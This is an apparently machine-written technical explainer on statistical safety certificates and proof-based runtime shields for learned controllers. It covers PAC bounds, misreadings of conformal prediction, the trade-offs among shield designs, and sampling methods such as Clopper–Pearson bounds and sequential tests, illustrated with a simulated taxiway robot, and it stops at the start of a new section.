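# Statistical safety certificates and proof-based shields for learned controllers

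## What a safety certificate claims

A safety certificate for a learned controller is a bound on the controller's unsafe behaviour, together with the assumptions under which that bound holds. A controller is the part of a machine that decides what the machine does next, such as how far to turn a wheel or when to brake. Engineers write conventional controllers by hand, whereas a learned controller is produced by training, often as a neural network with thousands or millions of parameters. Nobody can tell by reading those parameters whether the controller will steer a vehicle off the road. A certificate provides some assurance about this, and how much it provides depends largely on its assumptions.

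There are two established ways to obtain a safety certificate. An engineer can write a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings and prove a safety property of that model. Or the engineer can run the machine many times, count the failures, and work out how high its failure rate could be given that count. The first method needs a model. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that accurate models are often unavailable, and that the ones engineers have tend to be incomplete or too complex to use. Their survey covers a few hundred articles that seek guarantees from data instead.

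### A robot on a taxiway

A simulated wheeled robot from *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The robot follows the centreline of an airport taxiway. A neural network uses a camera image to estimate the robot's distance from the line and its angle to the line. The robot stands in for an aircraft, for which Boeing has developed an experimental system that does the same task with a network called TaxiNet.

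A state is everything the model records about the situation at one moment. This model sorts the robot's position into five bands (centre, left, far left, right, far right) and its heading into three (straight, turned left, turned right), giving 15 possible states. It leaves out speed and weather. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) gives the position bands in the aircraft version as 3.2 metres wide and the heading bands as about 23 degrees.

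An action is one of the controller's options, here "straight", "left" or "right". A policy is the rule that picks the action. The simplest policies depend only on the current state, while others use the whole history or pick at random. A run is the resulting sequence of states and actions. Every run begins on the centreline with the robot facing straight ahead.

In the model, the robot carries out the command with probability 0.9 and does each of the other two things with probability 0.05, to allow for wind or actuator errors. These probabilities make the model a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability distribution over next states for each state and action.

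The specification formally states which runs are safe, and deciding what counts as failure is a separate choice. The robot fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far. For the aircraft, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) sets the limits at 8 metres and 35 degrees. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports a much stricter requirement from Boeing for TaxiNet, that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. A certificate for the 8-metre limit does not establish that the aircraft meets the 1.5-metre limit. The 15-state model cannot express the stricter limit, because its middle band extends 1.6 metres to each side.

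When the robot is in the far-left band and turned left, going straight takes it off the taxiway and turning further left exceeds the heading limit, so only a right turn keeps it safe. Commanding "right" still fails 10% of the time, because the robot may go straight or turn left instead. Commanding "left" or "straight" fails 95% of the time. A shield is a runtime component that uses such a model to block or replace unsafe actions, and in this state it would allow only "right". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes placing the shield either ahead of the learned controller, where it provides a list of safe actions, or behind it, where it corrects unsafe choices.

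No shield can make this robot perfectly safe. Three left turns in a row cause it to fail from any starting state. Each unwanted turn has a probability of at least 0.05, so the chance of three in a row is at least 1 in 8,000. Given enough time, the robot is certain to fail. Any useful bound for it must therefore include a number of steps, called the horizon, as well as a probability.

### Two forms of claim

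The two traditions lead to statements that look alike in a summary and differ in nearly every part.

| | Proof about a model | Statistical certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | If the model and the specification are right, every permitted behaviour is safe, or is unsafe with probability at most p. | With confidence 1−β over the data, a fresh run from this distribution fails with probability at most ε. |
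| Scope | Every policy that the shield permits | The one controller under test |
| Main assumptions | Correct transition probabilities, a correctly known state | Test runs that represent the runs to come |
| Role of data | None, once the model is fixed | The whole basis of the bound |

For the taxiing robot, the proof can be done by hand. Suppose a shield permits only "straight" when the heading is straight, and only the correcting turn otherwise. To fail within two steps, the robot must first turn by accident (probability 0.1) and then turn the same way again when told to correct (probability 0.05). So p is 0.005 for a horizon of two steps. This figure has no confidence level because it isn't estimated from a sample.

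The calculation does use 0.9, the probability that the robot obeys, which somebody typed into the model as a constant. If the real robot obeys only 80% of the time, the theorem remains true of the model, but the real figure is 0.02, four times as high. The calculation also assumes that the shield knows the state. For the aircraft version, Păsăreanu and colleagues tested the TaxiNet network on 11,108 images. Among those where the aircraft pointed straight ahead, the network got the heading right 67.5% of the time. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) claim only that a shield keeps decisions safe "within the assumed model".

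A statistical certificate does not need the 0.9. The engineer runs the robot with its real tyres and camera, so the count reflects any slips or misreadings that occur. However, the certificate covers only the controller that was tested and lapses if the network is retrained, whereas a shield proof carries over to any policy placed behind the shield. The bound is also an average over runs, so a violation probability of 1% may mean a small risk on every run, or near-certain failure on the one run in a hundred that starts with the sun shining into the camera.

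### Risk and confidence

Statistical certificates of this type go by the name PAC guarantees, for "probably approximately correct". Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, describe them as having "two layers of probability". Write V for the true violation probability, the chance that a fresh run breaks the specification. V is a fixed number that nobody knows. The guarantee is

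P(V > ε) ≤ β,

where the outer probability P refers to the random draw of the test data. So ε is a bound on risk, and β is the chance of having drawn test data so lucky that the bound is false.

Suppose the robot completes 300 independent test runs without a failure. If V were exactly 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, and if V were larger, it would be even less likely. The engineer can therefore certify ε = 1% with 95% confidence. The same 300 runs also support a bound of 2.3% with 99.9% confidence. Both certificates are correct and describe the same robot, so their different bounds do not reflect a difference in safety.

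Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra runs than reducing risk. If every run is clean, a certificate with ε = 1% and β = 5% needs about 300 runs. Cutting β to one in a billion raises that to about 2,060, while cutting ε to just 0.1% and leaving β at 5% raises it to about 3,000. It is therefore worth checking ε when a certificate is advertised with "99.9999999% confidence".

The two layers also behave differently after deployment. Over 10,000 runs, a true certificate with ε = 1% still allows about 100 failures, spread over the runs. An error in the outer layer means that the test data were misleadingly favorable by chance, so the bound is false for all 10,000 runs, and running the controller longer does not correct it.

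A 95% confidence level means that the procedure will certify a robot whose violation probability is above the certified limit at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that 95% of issued certificates are true. If a factory's robots all have a violation probability of 1.1%, just above the limit, about 3.6% of them will get through 300 runs without a failure, and every certificate the factory issues will be false.

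Some guarantees have only one layer and are easy to mistake for PAC guarantees. Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out data, called the calibration set, to build prediction sets that contain the truth with a chosen probability, 1−α. In its basic form, that probability is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases, so statisticians call it marginal coverage. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the distribution of the coverage that a single calibration set delivers. By its formula, with 99 calibration points and a target of 90%, 46% of calibration sets deliver less than 90% coverage. The marginal claim is still true, but an engineer has only one calibration set, and it may well be one of those that fall short. Calibration-conditional coverage restores the outer layer by guaranteeing, with confidence 1−β, that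 the calibration set in use achieves the target.

*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) identifies three 2024 papers on the safety of robots and control systems that mistook a conformal guarantee for a bound on failure probability. In its counterexample, a conformal predictor takes the results of two recorded runs and outputs "the next run will be safe" unless both runs failed, in which case it outputs "safe or failed". The theorem behind the predictor implies, for instance, that with probability at least 25% over the two recorded runs, the output will be correct for at least half of new runs.

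Suppose the robot's true failure probability is 60%. The output "safe" is then correct for only 40% of new runs, which misses the target. The output "safe or failed" is always correct, and it appears whenever both recorded runs failed, which has probability 36%. Since 36% is more than 25%, the theorem holds, but only because of an output that gives no information. The guarantee is about how often the set predictor's output is correct, not about the failure probability. Reading the theorem as "with 25% confidence, the failure probability is at most 50%" therefore gives a statement that is false for every possible pair of recorded runs.

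Coppola and Mazo recommend ordinary confidence intervals for a proportion, which date from the 1930s. Dietrich and colleagues attribute part of the problem to one of the 2024 papers deriving its error rate from observed failures, when that rate has to be fixed in advance. They also calculate how a valid correction affects the bound. With 1,500 test samples, a conformal bound that allows for every possible failure count averaged 2.80%, compared with 2.26% for a bound based on counting failures in fresh data. The error in the published numbers may therefore be modest, but the simpler counting method gave a tighter bound and answers the safety engineer's question.

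The notation can also mislead. Lindemann and colleagues use δ for the accepted failure probability of a new case, while Coppola and Mazo use it for the outer layer, the chance of unlucky calibration data. Two certificates with δ = 0.01 may therefore guarantee very different things.

### Independent and exchangeable data

The 300-run calculation, which multiplied 0.99 by itself 300 times, is valid only if the runs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every sample comes from the same distribution and none influences another. Scarbro and colleagues came close to meeting this condition with their images by placing the robot at random on the simulated taxiway for each of 5,500 photographs.

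Exchangeability is a weaker condition. Samples are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable. All i.i.d. samples are exchangeable, but exchangeable samples need not be independent. The standard example, in Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, is drawing without replacement. If an engineer shuffles the 5,500 photographs and draws 825 of them, each draw changes the probabilities for the next, but every order is still equally probable.

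Marginal coverage needs only exchangeability, whereas the PAC bounds that Dietrich and colleagues compare all assume i.i.d. data. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A tutorial on conformal prediction*, note that averaging several distributions generally keeps exchangeability but destroys independence. For example, the robot's 300 test runs might all take place on one day, which is equally likely to be dry or wet, and the robot might never fail on dry ground but fail 10% of the time on wet. The runs are exchangeable but not independent, because they share the same weather. Half of all such campaigns will fall on dry days and show 300 clean runs. A certificate of "1% with 95% confidence" for runs in general would be wrong in every one of those campaigns, because each run, taken alone, has a 5% probability of violation.

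Successive camera frames from one run are neither i.i.d. nor exchangeable. Each frame looks almost exactly like the one before it, and because every run starts with the camera directly above the centreline, shuffling the frames would be easy to detect. Ten thousand frames from one run may hold little more information than a few dozen, and a formula that treats them as 10,000 independent samples will return a bound that is far too small. A common solution is to treat each whole run as one sample. Frames within a run can then depend on each other in any way, provided each run starts afresh under conditions drawn from the same distribution.

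People have long worried that the future may not resemble the data they have. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, cites the historian Glenn Shafer on Leibniz's objection to Bernoulli that causes change over time, and so probabilities do too. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes images are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and they call relaxing this assumption a challenge for future research.

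### Where the methods came from

Statistical certificates have an older history than shields. Abraham Wald developed sequential tests during the Second World War so that inspectors of military supplies could stop sampling as soon as they had enough evidence. Leslie Valiant's "A theory of the learnable" (1984) gave computer science the two-layer guarantee now called PAC. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out conformal prediction in a 2005 book. In the early 2000s, researchers in formal verification, who usually relied on exhaustive proof, began using sampled runs to estimate or test whether a system meets its specification. This became statistical model checking. In control engineering, Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi's scenario approach (2006) optimises a design against randomly sampled constraints and bounds the chance that a new constraint will be violated. Shields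 grew out of the synthesis of programs from logical specifications. Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed them in 2015 as a runtime safeguard for existing systems, and Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, in a 2018 conference paper. The taxiing robot of 2025 combines both traditions, with a shield computed from an MDP and conformal prediction applied to its camera.

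## What a shield proves, and what it takes as given

A shield checks one action at a time, but its proof covers the rest of the run. This is easiest to see in the classical shield, which tolerates no failures. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate it with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre a second may flow out at any time. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. A learned controller operates the valve with the goal of saving energy.

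### Keeping to the states where danger is avoidable

The computation starts with every state that satisfies the specification, removes any state in which every available action might lead outside the set, and repeats until there is nothing left to remove. A tank at 98 litres whose valve must stay open for one more second is removed early, because it might gain 2 litres and reach the limit. A tank at 96 litres whose valve must stay open for two more seconds is removed next, because a second later it might be at 98 litres with one second left. The remaining states form the winning region. The name comes from game theory, since the algorithm treats the surroundings as an opponent who always picks the worst possible flow.

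The shield permits an action only if every possible next state lies in the winning region. For the tank, this means the valve may not open above 93 litres or close below 4. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) states that the amount of computation is proportional to the number of states, and the tank needs only 602.

The global guarantee follows by induction. Every state in the winning region has at least one permitted action, because the passes remove any state without one, and every permitted action leads to a state in the region. A run that starts in the region therefore never leaves it. The argument does not depend on how the controller chooses among the permitted actions, so it holds for a trained network, an untrained one and one designed to cause an accident. It does require the run to start in the winning region. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for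 Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) considers only such runs and calls it "hopeless" to ensure safety from anywhere else.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, taking it would leave a nonzero chance of failure whatever the controller did afterwards. The certificate covers the controller and shield together, and they warn against removing the shield after training. A controller that trained behind a shield may still propose unsafe actions, because the shield replaced them during training and the controller never had to learn to avoid them.

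No shield can make the taxiing robot perfectly safe, so the classical shield is useless for it. The first pass removes 12 of the 15 states and the second removes the other three, which leaves the winning region empty.

### Allowing some risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, responded to this problem with the δ-shield, which compares each action with the safest one available. For every action a in a state, a model checker (a program that computes exactly which properties a model has) finds val(a), the probability of eventual failure if the controller takes a and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits a when

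δ · val(a) ≤ the smallest val in that state.

With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5 it allows actions that carry up to twice the unavoidable risk. It always allows the safest action, so the controller always has at least one action available.

Jansen and colleagues gave an agent learning to play Pac-Man a shield that looked ten steps ahead. Over 300 training games on a small board with one ghost, the shield raised the agent's win rate from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, the win rate rose only from 1% to 7%, because ten steps did not give enough warning of being surrounded.

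But a δ-shield doesn't bound the overall probability of failure. The value it assigns to an action assumes safe behaviour afterwards, which the shield doesn't enforce. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that "a sequence of bad choices" may lead to failure with high probability.

Heck and colleagues give a three-step model in which this happens. At each of the first two steps, the controller chooses between a harmless action and a risky one that fails 10% of the time. The third step fails 10% of the time regardless. Suppose the specification allows a 20% chance of failure. One risky action brings the total to 19%, which is within the limit, but two bring it to 27.1%. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 permits the first risky action because 19% is less than twice the unavoidable 10%. The calculation at the second step is the same, so the shield permits the second risky action too. Raising δ above about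 0.53 blocks both, even though one alone would be acceptable. To permit either risky action but not both, a shield has to keep a record of what happened at the first step.

### Why safety and full permissiveness conflict

Memory is enough for the three-step model but not in general, as Heck and colleagues prove with another small model. In it, a coin toss sends a machine into room A or room B. Each room has a safe exit and a fatal one, and the specification tolerates a 50% chance of failure. A policy that takes the fatal exit in only one room, whether A or B, fails half the time, so it counts as safe. A policy that takes the fatal exit in both rooms always fails.

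Suppose the machine is in room A and the controller proposes the fatal exit. If the shield blocks the exit, it interferes with the first policy, which was safe. If the shield permits the exit, it must block the fatal exit in room B, and so interferes with the second policy, which was also safe. For every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct a five-state MDP on which no shield can both keep every policy within the threshold and avoid interfering with any safe policy.

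A better algorithm would not resolve this conflict. The failure probability depends on the whole tree of possible runs, but a shield observes only one path through the tree and has no information about what the controller would have done on the other paths. When the threshold is zero, the conflict disappears because every path must be safe by itself, so the classical shield can have both properties.

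Heck and colleagues then describe an achievable alternative, an optimistic shield that assumes the controller would have acted as safely as possible on every path it did not take. The shield starts with a risk budget, equal to the threshold minus the unavoidable risk, and subtracts the extra risk of each choice, weighted by the probability of reaching that choice. In the three-step model, the budget is 0.1. The first risky action uses 0.09 and the second would use another 0.081, so the shield blocks the second. The shield never interferes with a safe policy. In the two-room model, however, the budget is 0.5 and each fatal exit uses 0.5, so the shield permits the fatal exit in whichever room the machine enters, and the machine always fails.

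The pessimistic shield is based on the opposite assumption, that the controller would have chosen the most dangerous actions everywhere else. The controller must first act safely enough to bring the worst case below the threshold. In the three-step model, it must take the harmless action before it may take the risky one. In the two-room model, it may never use a fatal exit. This shield is always safe, but it blocks many safe policies.

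Saturated shields lie between the two. A saturated shield is safe, but permitting even one more policy would make it unsafe. For the two rooms, one saturated shield permits the fatal exit only in A, and another permits it only in B. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists but give no algorithm that computes one outright. Their procedure approaches one from below, starting with only the safest actions. It takes situations from a log of the controller's behaviour, adds one permission at a time, recomputes the worst-case failure probability and keeps the permission if that probability stays within the threshold. The order matters, because early permissions can raise the failure probability enough to rule out later ones.

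An online version adds permissions while the machine operates, but only between runs, because updating during a run would be unsafe. In the two-room model, a shield that updated during a run would allow the fatal exit in whichever room the run reached, A or B.

Heck and colleagues tested these shields in four simulated environments, each with three controllers and three thresholds. The table shows one of these cases: a drone-delivery model with about 87,000 states, a controller that ignores safety, and a threshold of 20%. The figures for the optimistic, pessimistic and online shields are estimates from simulation.

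| Shield | Failure probability | Actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | all |
| Classical | 0% | 16.0% |
| δ-shield (additive version) | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Optimistic | 58.6% | 96.7% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 16.0% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 74.3% |
| Built online | 19.7% | 73.3% |

The δ-shield combined low risk with few blocked actions here only by luck. On a power-management model with a threshold of 1%, the same type of shield blocked nothing and the failure probability was 47.9%. In every case, the pessimistic shield permitted hardly anything that the classical one did not. The shields built from logs always kept the failure probability within the threshold, but they need a lot of relevant data. When a controller acted at random in a smaller drone model, a shield built from a million logged steps did no better than the classical one, presumably because such a controller rarely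 repeats a history.

### A fixed limit on every step

Scarbro and colleagues take a simpler route to an overall bound. Their shield uses an absolute limit λ in place of a comparison with the safest action. It permits an action only if the probability of failure within a chosen lookahead, assuming the safest behaviour afterwards, is at most λ. Each permitted action then has at most a chance λ of causing failure at once, so the run survives each step with probability at least 1−λ. Over n steps,

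P(failure within n steps) ≤ 1 − (1−λ)ⁿ.

This holds for every policy behind the shield, provided the first state has a permitted action and the run never reaches a stuck state. A stuck state is one that is not yet a failure but in which the shield permits no action.

The bound weakens quickly as n grows. With λ = 0.1 and n = 30, it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, which is almost no guarantee. A bound of 5% over 30 steps would require a λ of about 0.0017. A better proof cannot improve the formula in general, because Scarbro and colleagues give a two-state model that reaches the bound exactly.

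The taxiing robot shows why λ is hard to choose. With λ = 0.1 and a lookahead of one step, each of its 15 states has a permitted action, so the theorem applies and bounds the probability of failure within 30 steps at 96%. The true worst case isn't much better. A bad controller can steer to the far-left band, straighten up, and keep commanding "straight" at a 5% risk per step, and about four in five such runs fail within 30 steps. With λ = 0.0017, the robot has no permitted action once a gust turns it, because even the correct response fails 5% of the time.

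So an absolute limit can leave the controller with no permitted action, whereas a δ-shield always permits one but does not guarantee the bound. Scarbro and colleagues construct a model in which the chance of getting stuck can be arbitrarily close to 1, so that chance has no general limit below 1. When the controller gets stuck, they suggest stopping or handing over to manual control. This is reasonable for an aircraft on a taxiway but much less so for one in the air, and in either case the certificate must also cover the fallback.

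Anyone who has the model can use a model checker to compute the largest failure probability over all policies that the shield permits. This improves on the formula and is a more useful measure of safety than λ.

### What has to be true of the real machine

All these results are theorems about a model. Whether they hold for a real machine depends first on whether the model includes everything that can happen next. A classical shield uses only the list of possible next states (the support of the transition probabilities), so it does not change if the robot carries out commands correctly 80% of the time instead of 90%. But the list must be complete, and data can refute that far more easily than confirm it. One second with an inflow of 2.5 litres would disprove the tank model. After 3,000 independent seconds without such a breach, an engineer can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that breaches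 occur less than about once in a thousand seconds. If the list is justified this way, the shield's guarantee is statistical rather than absolute.

Probabilistic shields need probabilities, which Heck and colleagues assume are known exactly. Repeated trials can estimate them, but small errors build up from step to step. If each step's distribution is wrong by one percentage point, the failure probability over 30 steps can be wrong by as much as 26 points. Jansen and colleagues, who learned their ghosts' behaviour from observed frequencies, cite this buildup as one reason to look only a few steps ahead.

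The abstraction is a separate assumption. A model with 15 states treats every position within a band as the same, although a robot at the outer edge of the far-left band is surely closer to failure than one at the inner edge. For a classical shield, the abstraction must be conservative, meaning that the model has a counterpart for everything the real system can do. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system can fail only after its observed behaviour has contradicted the abstraction. A monitor could therefore detect the contradiction, but the theorem does not guarantee how long before the failure it would appear. An engineer can test an abstraction fairly directly by starting the robot at different points within one band and checking whether the outcomes differ.

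A shield also needs the correct label for the current state. The label may be wrong, as TaxiNet's often was, or it may arrive late, a case that *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* addresses. Testing on images with known positions can show how often the label is wrong, at least in conditions like those in the images.

A shield also relies on its failure probabilities being computed correctly. When the robot is in the far-left band and turned left, its safest command has a failure risk of 0.05 + 0.05, exactly the limit of 0.1, so a rounding error in the last digit could make the shield block that command and leave the robot stuck. Value iteration, a standard way of computing these probabilities, can produce larger errors. When there is no fixed horizon, it typically starts at zero and rises towards the true failure probability. A common rule stops it once successive values barely change,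 which can happen well below the true probability and so understate the risk. Test runs are a poor way to catch such errors, so it is better to compute an upper bound alongside the lower one or repeat the calculation in exact arithmetic.

The specification is the only assumption that data cannot test, because people have to decide what counts as failure. A run that meets the specification but damages one of the robot's wheels is a good reason to rewrite the specification only if someone already considers a damaged wheel a failure. The specification for the hot-water tank covers water level and valve wear but not temperature, so a shield can be correct even if the tank scalds its users. A statistical certificate has the same limitation, because an engineer must define failure before counting failures.

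## Testing a finished controller by repeated simulation

Statistical model checking tests a finished controller in simulation. An engineer first fixes the specification and the horizon, for instance that the taxiing robot must stay on the taxiway and within its heading limit for 30 steps. A simulator then produces N runs, each with fresh random numbers. A program marks each run as safe or failed, and a formula turns the number of failures into a bound on the probability of failure that holds with confidence 1−β.

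The procedure treats the controller as a black box, so a network with millions of parameters is no harder to test than a hand-written rule. The size of the system model hardly matters either, because the simulator stores only the current state of the current run. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that sampling can handle models with billions of states, which an exact model checker would have to explore exhaustively. Independent runs are also easier to arrange in a simulator than on a real runway. The main mistake to avoid is reusing a seed (the random number generator's starting value), which repeats an old run and adds no information.

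### From a count to a bound

When every run is clean, the earlier calculation for 300 runs works for any ε and β. A controller with violation probability ε completes N clean runs with probability (1−ε)ᴺ, and the certificate needs this to be at most β. Taking logarithms of (1−ε)ᴺ ≤ β and dividing by ln(1−ε), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the zero-failure rule:

N ≥ ln β / ln(1−ε).

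For ε = 0.001 and β = 0.01, the right-hand side is 4,602.9, so the engineer needs 4,603 clean runs. At 95% confidence, the number needed is roughly 3/ε.

A single failure makes the rule useless, and the engineer then needs the Clopper–Pearson bound. For k failures in N runs, the upper bound is the value u at which k or fewer failures would have probability exactly β:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) uⁱ (1−u)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β.

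When there are no failures (k = 0), the Clopper–Pearson bound reduces to the zero-failure rule. For 4,603 runs, the 99% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.1% with no failures and 0.144% with one. *CORE-RL* (2026) treats learned policies as black boxes and certifies them with the Clopper–Pearson method, because the method's confidence level holds for every sample size and every true failure probability.

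A one-sided interval gives a tighter upper bound on the failure probability than a two-sided interval at the same confidence level. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives 83.2% as the lower end of the two-sided 95% interval for the success rate of a robot that succeeds in all 20 trials, so its failure probability could be as high as 16.8%. A safety certificate needs only an upper bound on failure, so all of β can go to that side, which lowers the bound to 13.9% for the same 20 trials.

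An engineer who wants to know the violation probability to within a half-width w, whatever it turns out to be, can use the Okamoto–Hoeffding bound. The probability that the observed failure rate is too high by w or more is at most e^(−2Nw²), and the same goes for a rate that is too low. Setting each of these to β/2 gives

N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2w²).

With w = 0.01 and β = 0.05, Hoeffding's bound requires 18,445 runs. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, calculate that the Clopper–Pearson interval achieves the same precision with at most 9,701. The difference is much larger for small risks. To certify a failure rate of at most 0.1% with 99% confidence, a one-sided Hoeffding bound needs about 2.3 million runs without a failure, 500 times as many as the zero-failure rule. This is because Hoeffding's bound allows for a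 failure rate near one half, where counts vary most, and doesn't account for the smaller variation when the rate is near zero.

The textbook confidence interval based on the normal distribution makes a controller look safer than the tests justify. If no run fails, the estimated failure rate and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval has zero width, even after only five runs. Safety testing mostly deals with failure rates near zero, where this problem arises. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of 11 statistical model checkers and found normal approximations in several of them. Of the ten tools that could calculate how many runs a requested precision needs, only two used a method with a proven confidence level. Both used the Okamoto bound, which requires more runs than necessary. Readers of a certificate should therefore check which formula produced it.

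The same calculation applies to a held-out test set in machine learning, where each test example takes the place of a run and a wrong answer counts as a failure. If a perception network labels 4,603 fresh images correctly, its error rate on images from the same distribution is at most 0.1%, with 99% confidence. *How to Learn a Model Checker* (2017) used hypothesis tests from statistical model checking to certify a learned classifier's accuracy in this way. But the error rate per image doesn't give the probability of a violation per run, because a 30-step run uses 30 images and whether a wrong label matters depends on where the robot is. Both calculations are also invalid if the engineer chose the network or controller using the same data.

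### Stopping early

Wald's sequential test checks the evidence after every run, so it doesn't waste 4,603 runs on a controller that crashes one time in twenty. The engineer chooses two failure rates, one low enough to pass, say 0.02%, and one too high to pass, say 0.1%. The test tracks how many times more probable the results so far would be at 0.1% than at 0.02%. A failure multiplies this ratio by 5, and a clean run multiplies it by about 0.9992. The controller passes if the ratio falls to 0.01 and fails the test if it reaches 20. With these limits, a controller with a 0.1% failure rate has at most a 1% chance of passing, and one with a 0.02% failure rate has at most a 5% chance of being rejected.

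A controller that crashes in one run out of twenty usually fails the test at its second crash, after about 40 runs. A controller that never fails passes after about 5,750 runs, compared with the 4,603 that the zero-failure rule requires, and each failure adds about 2,000 more. In return, good controllers are much less likely to be rejected through bad luck. Under the zero-failure rule, a controller with a violation probability of 0.02% has a 60% chance of failing at least once in its 4,603 runs.

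The sequential test saves the most simulation runs when the controller is clearly bad. If the true failure rate lies between the two named rates, the test may return either verdict, and it may run for a long time before it does. It also doesn't estimate the failure rate.

Roboticists use sequential tests mostly to compare two controllers, because trials on hardware are slow. *Physical AI* estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per controller, and reports a sequential test that cuts the number of trials by up to 32%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests from success or failure to more informative measures of performance.

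Wald's test allows results to be checked repeatedly during testing, but the Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the number of runs is fixed in advance, and stopping when the result looks good invalidates it. Suppose an engineer plans 4,603 runs and sees one failure. The formula would accept one failure in about 6,640 runs, so the engineer continues to that number and issues the certificate if there are no more failures. A controller exactly at the 0.1% limit now has a 1.6% chance of passing at either point, instead of the stated 1%, and each further extension increases that chance.

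In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove that, for the standard intervals at small enough error levels, there are cases in which an engineer who keeps checking will, with probability 1, eventually see an interval that excludes the true value. Published algorithms for MDPs with unknown transition probabilities also check repeatedly. They sample the MDP, compute an interval for every transition, derive a bound on the overall probability, and take more samples if the bound is too loose. Kueffner and colleagues found that most of these algorithms use the whole error allowance β in every round, which invalidates their proofs. Only one of the earlier methods that they discuss, from 2019, divided β among the rounds.

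A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true failure probability with probability at least 1−β. An engineer can therefore stop at any moment, for any reason. One way to build such a sequence is to give every candidate value q for the failure probability a score, starting at 1. Before each run, the engineer predicts the failure probability from the earlier runs. After the run, the engineer multiplies the score by the outcome's probability under the prediction and divides it by the outcome's probability under q. If q is the true value, the expected score stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the score ever reaches 1/β is at most β. The engineer can therefore discard q once its score reaches 1/β. The calculation resembles Wald's, except that a running prediction replaces one of the two fixed failure rates.

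The freedom to stop costs extra runs. For a certificate of 0.1% with 99% confidence and no failures, the requirements are:

| When the engineer may look at the results | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| Once, after a number of runs fixed in advance | 4,603 |
| At five planned moments, with β/5 for each | 6,212 |
| After every run, with a confidence sequence | about 14,200 |

The last figure is for a sequence whose first prediction gives equal weight to all failure rates. Starting with a prediction that favours low rates would reduce the figure. For a simple pass-or-fail campaign, a few planned looks at the results are probably the better choice.

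In the MDP setting, where the algorithm must check its estimates often, the new methods used far fewer samples than the old ones. On a set of standard benchmark models, the best confidence sequence needed on average 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while the 2019 method needed 50 times as many. Confidence sequences account for only part of this difference, since the ratio fell from 50 to 5.9 when Kueffner and colleagues kept the old loop but gave it Clopper–Pearson intervals and a better schedule of checks.

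### Rare failures

Certifying a violation probability of one in a billion with 95% confidence takes about three billion clean runs. Importance sampling can reduce the number by making failures common in the simulation and then correcting for the change. The shielded taxiing robot's failure probability of 0.005 over two steps came from an accidental turn (0.1) followed by another the same way (0.05). In the simulator, the engineer can raise both probabilities to 0.5. A quarter of the runs now fail, and each failed run counts as

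(0.1 / 0.5) × (0.05 / 0.5) = 0.02

of a failure. The average is 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, as it should be, and the estimate reaches a given precision with about one sixty-sixth of the runs.

This works so well because the engineer knew how the robot fails. If there is a second route to failure that the altered simulation makes rarer, the few runs that take it carry very large weights, and most samples will contain none of them. The estimate then comes out too low and looks precise. Budde and colleagues show that the normal approximation can be very unreliable when large values are rare. In one small model, a nominal 95% interval from 500 runs contained the true average only about 39% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson formula does not apply, because each run now produces a weight instead of a yes or no. Hoeffding's inequality applies if the engineer can prove a maximum weight, which is 0.02 in the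 robot example.

Calculating the weights also requires the true probabilities, so engineers cannot use importance sampling on a real runway, where the probability of a gust is unknown. If the model's gust probability of 0.05 is wrong, the result will be wrong too. Importance splitting does not change the probabilities. Whenever a run gets close to failure, the simulator makes several copies of it, divides the run's weight among them and continues each one separately. The engineer still has to define "close to failure", and a poor definition wastes most of the copies.

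### Runs without a fixed end

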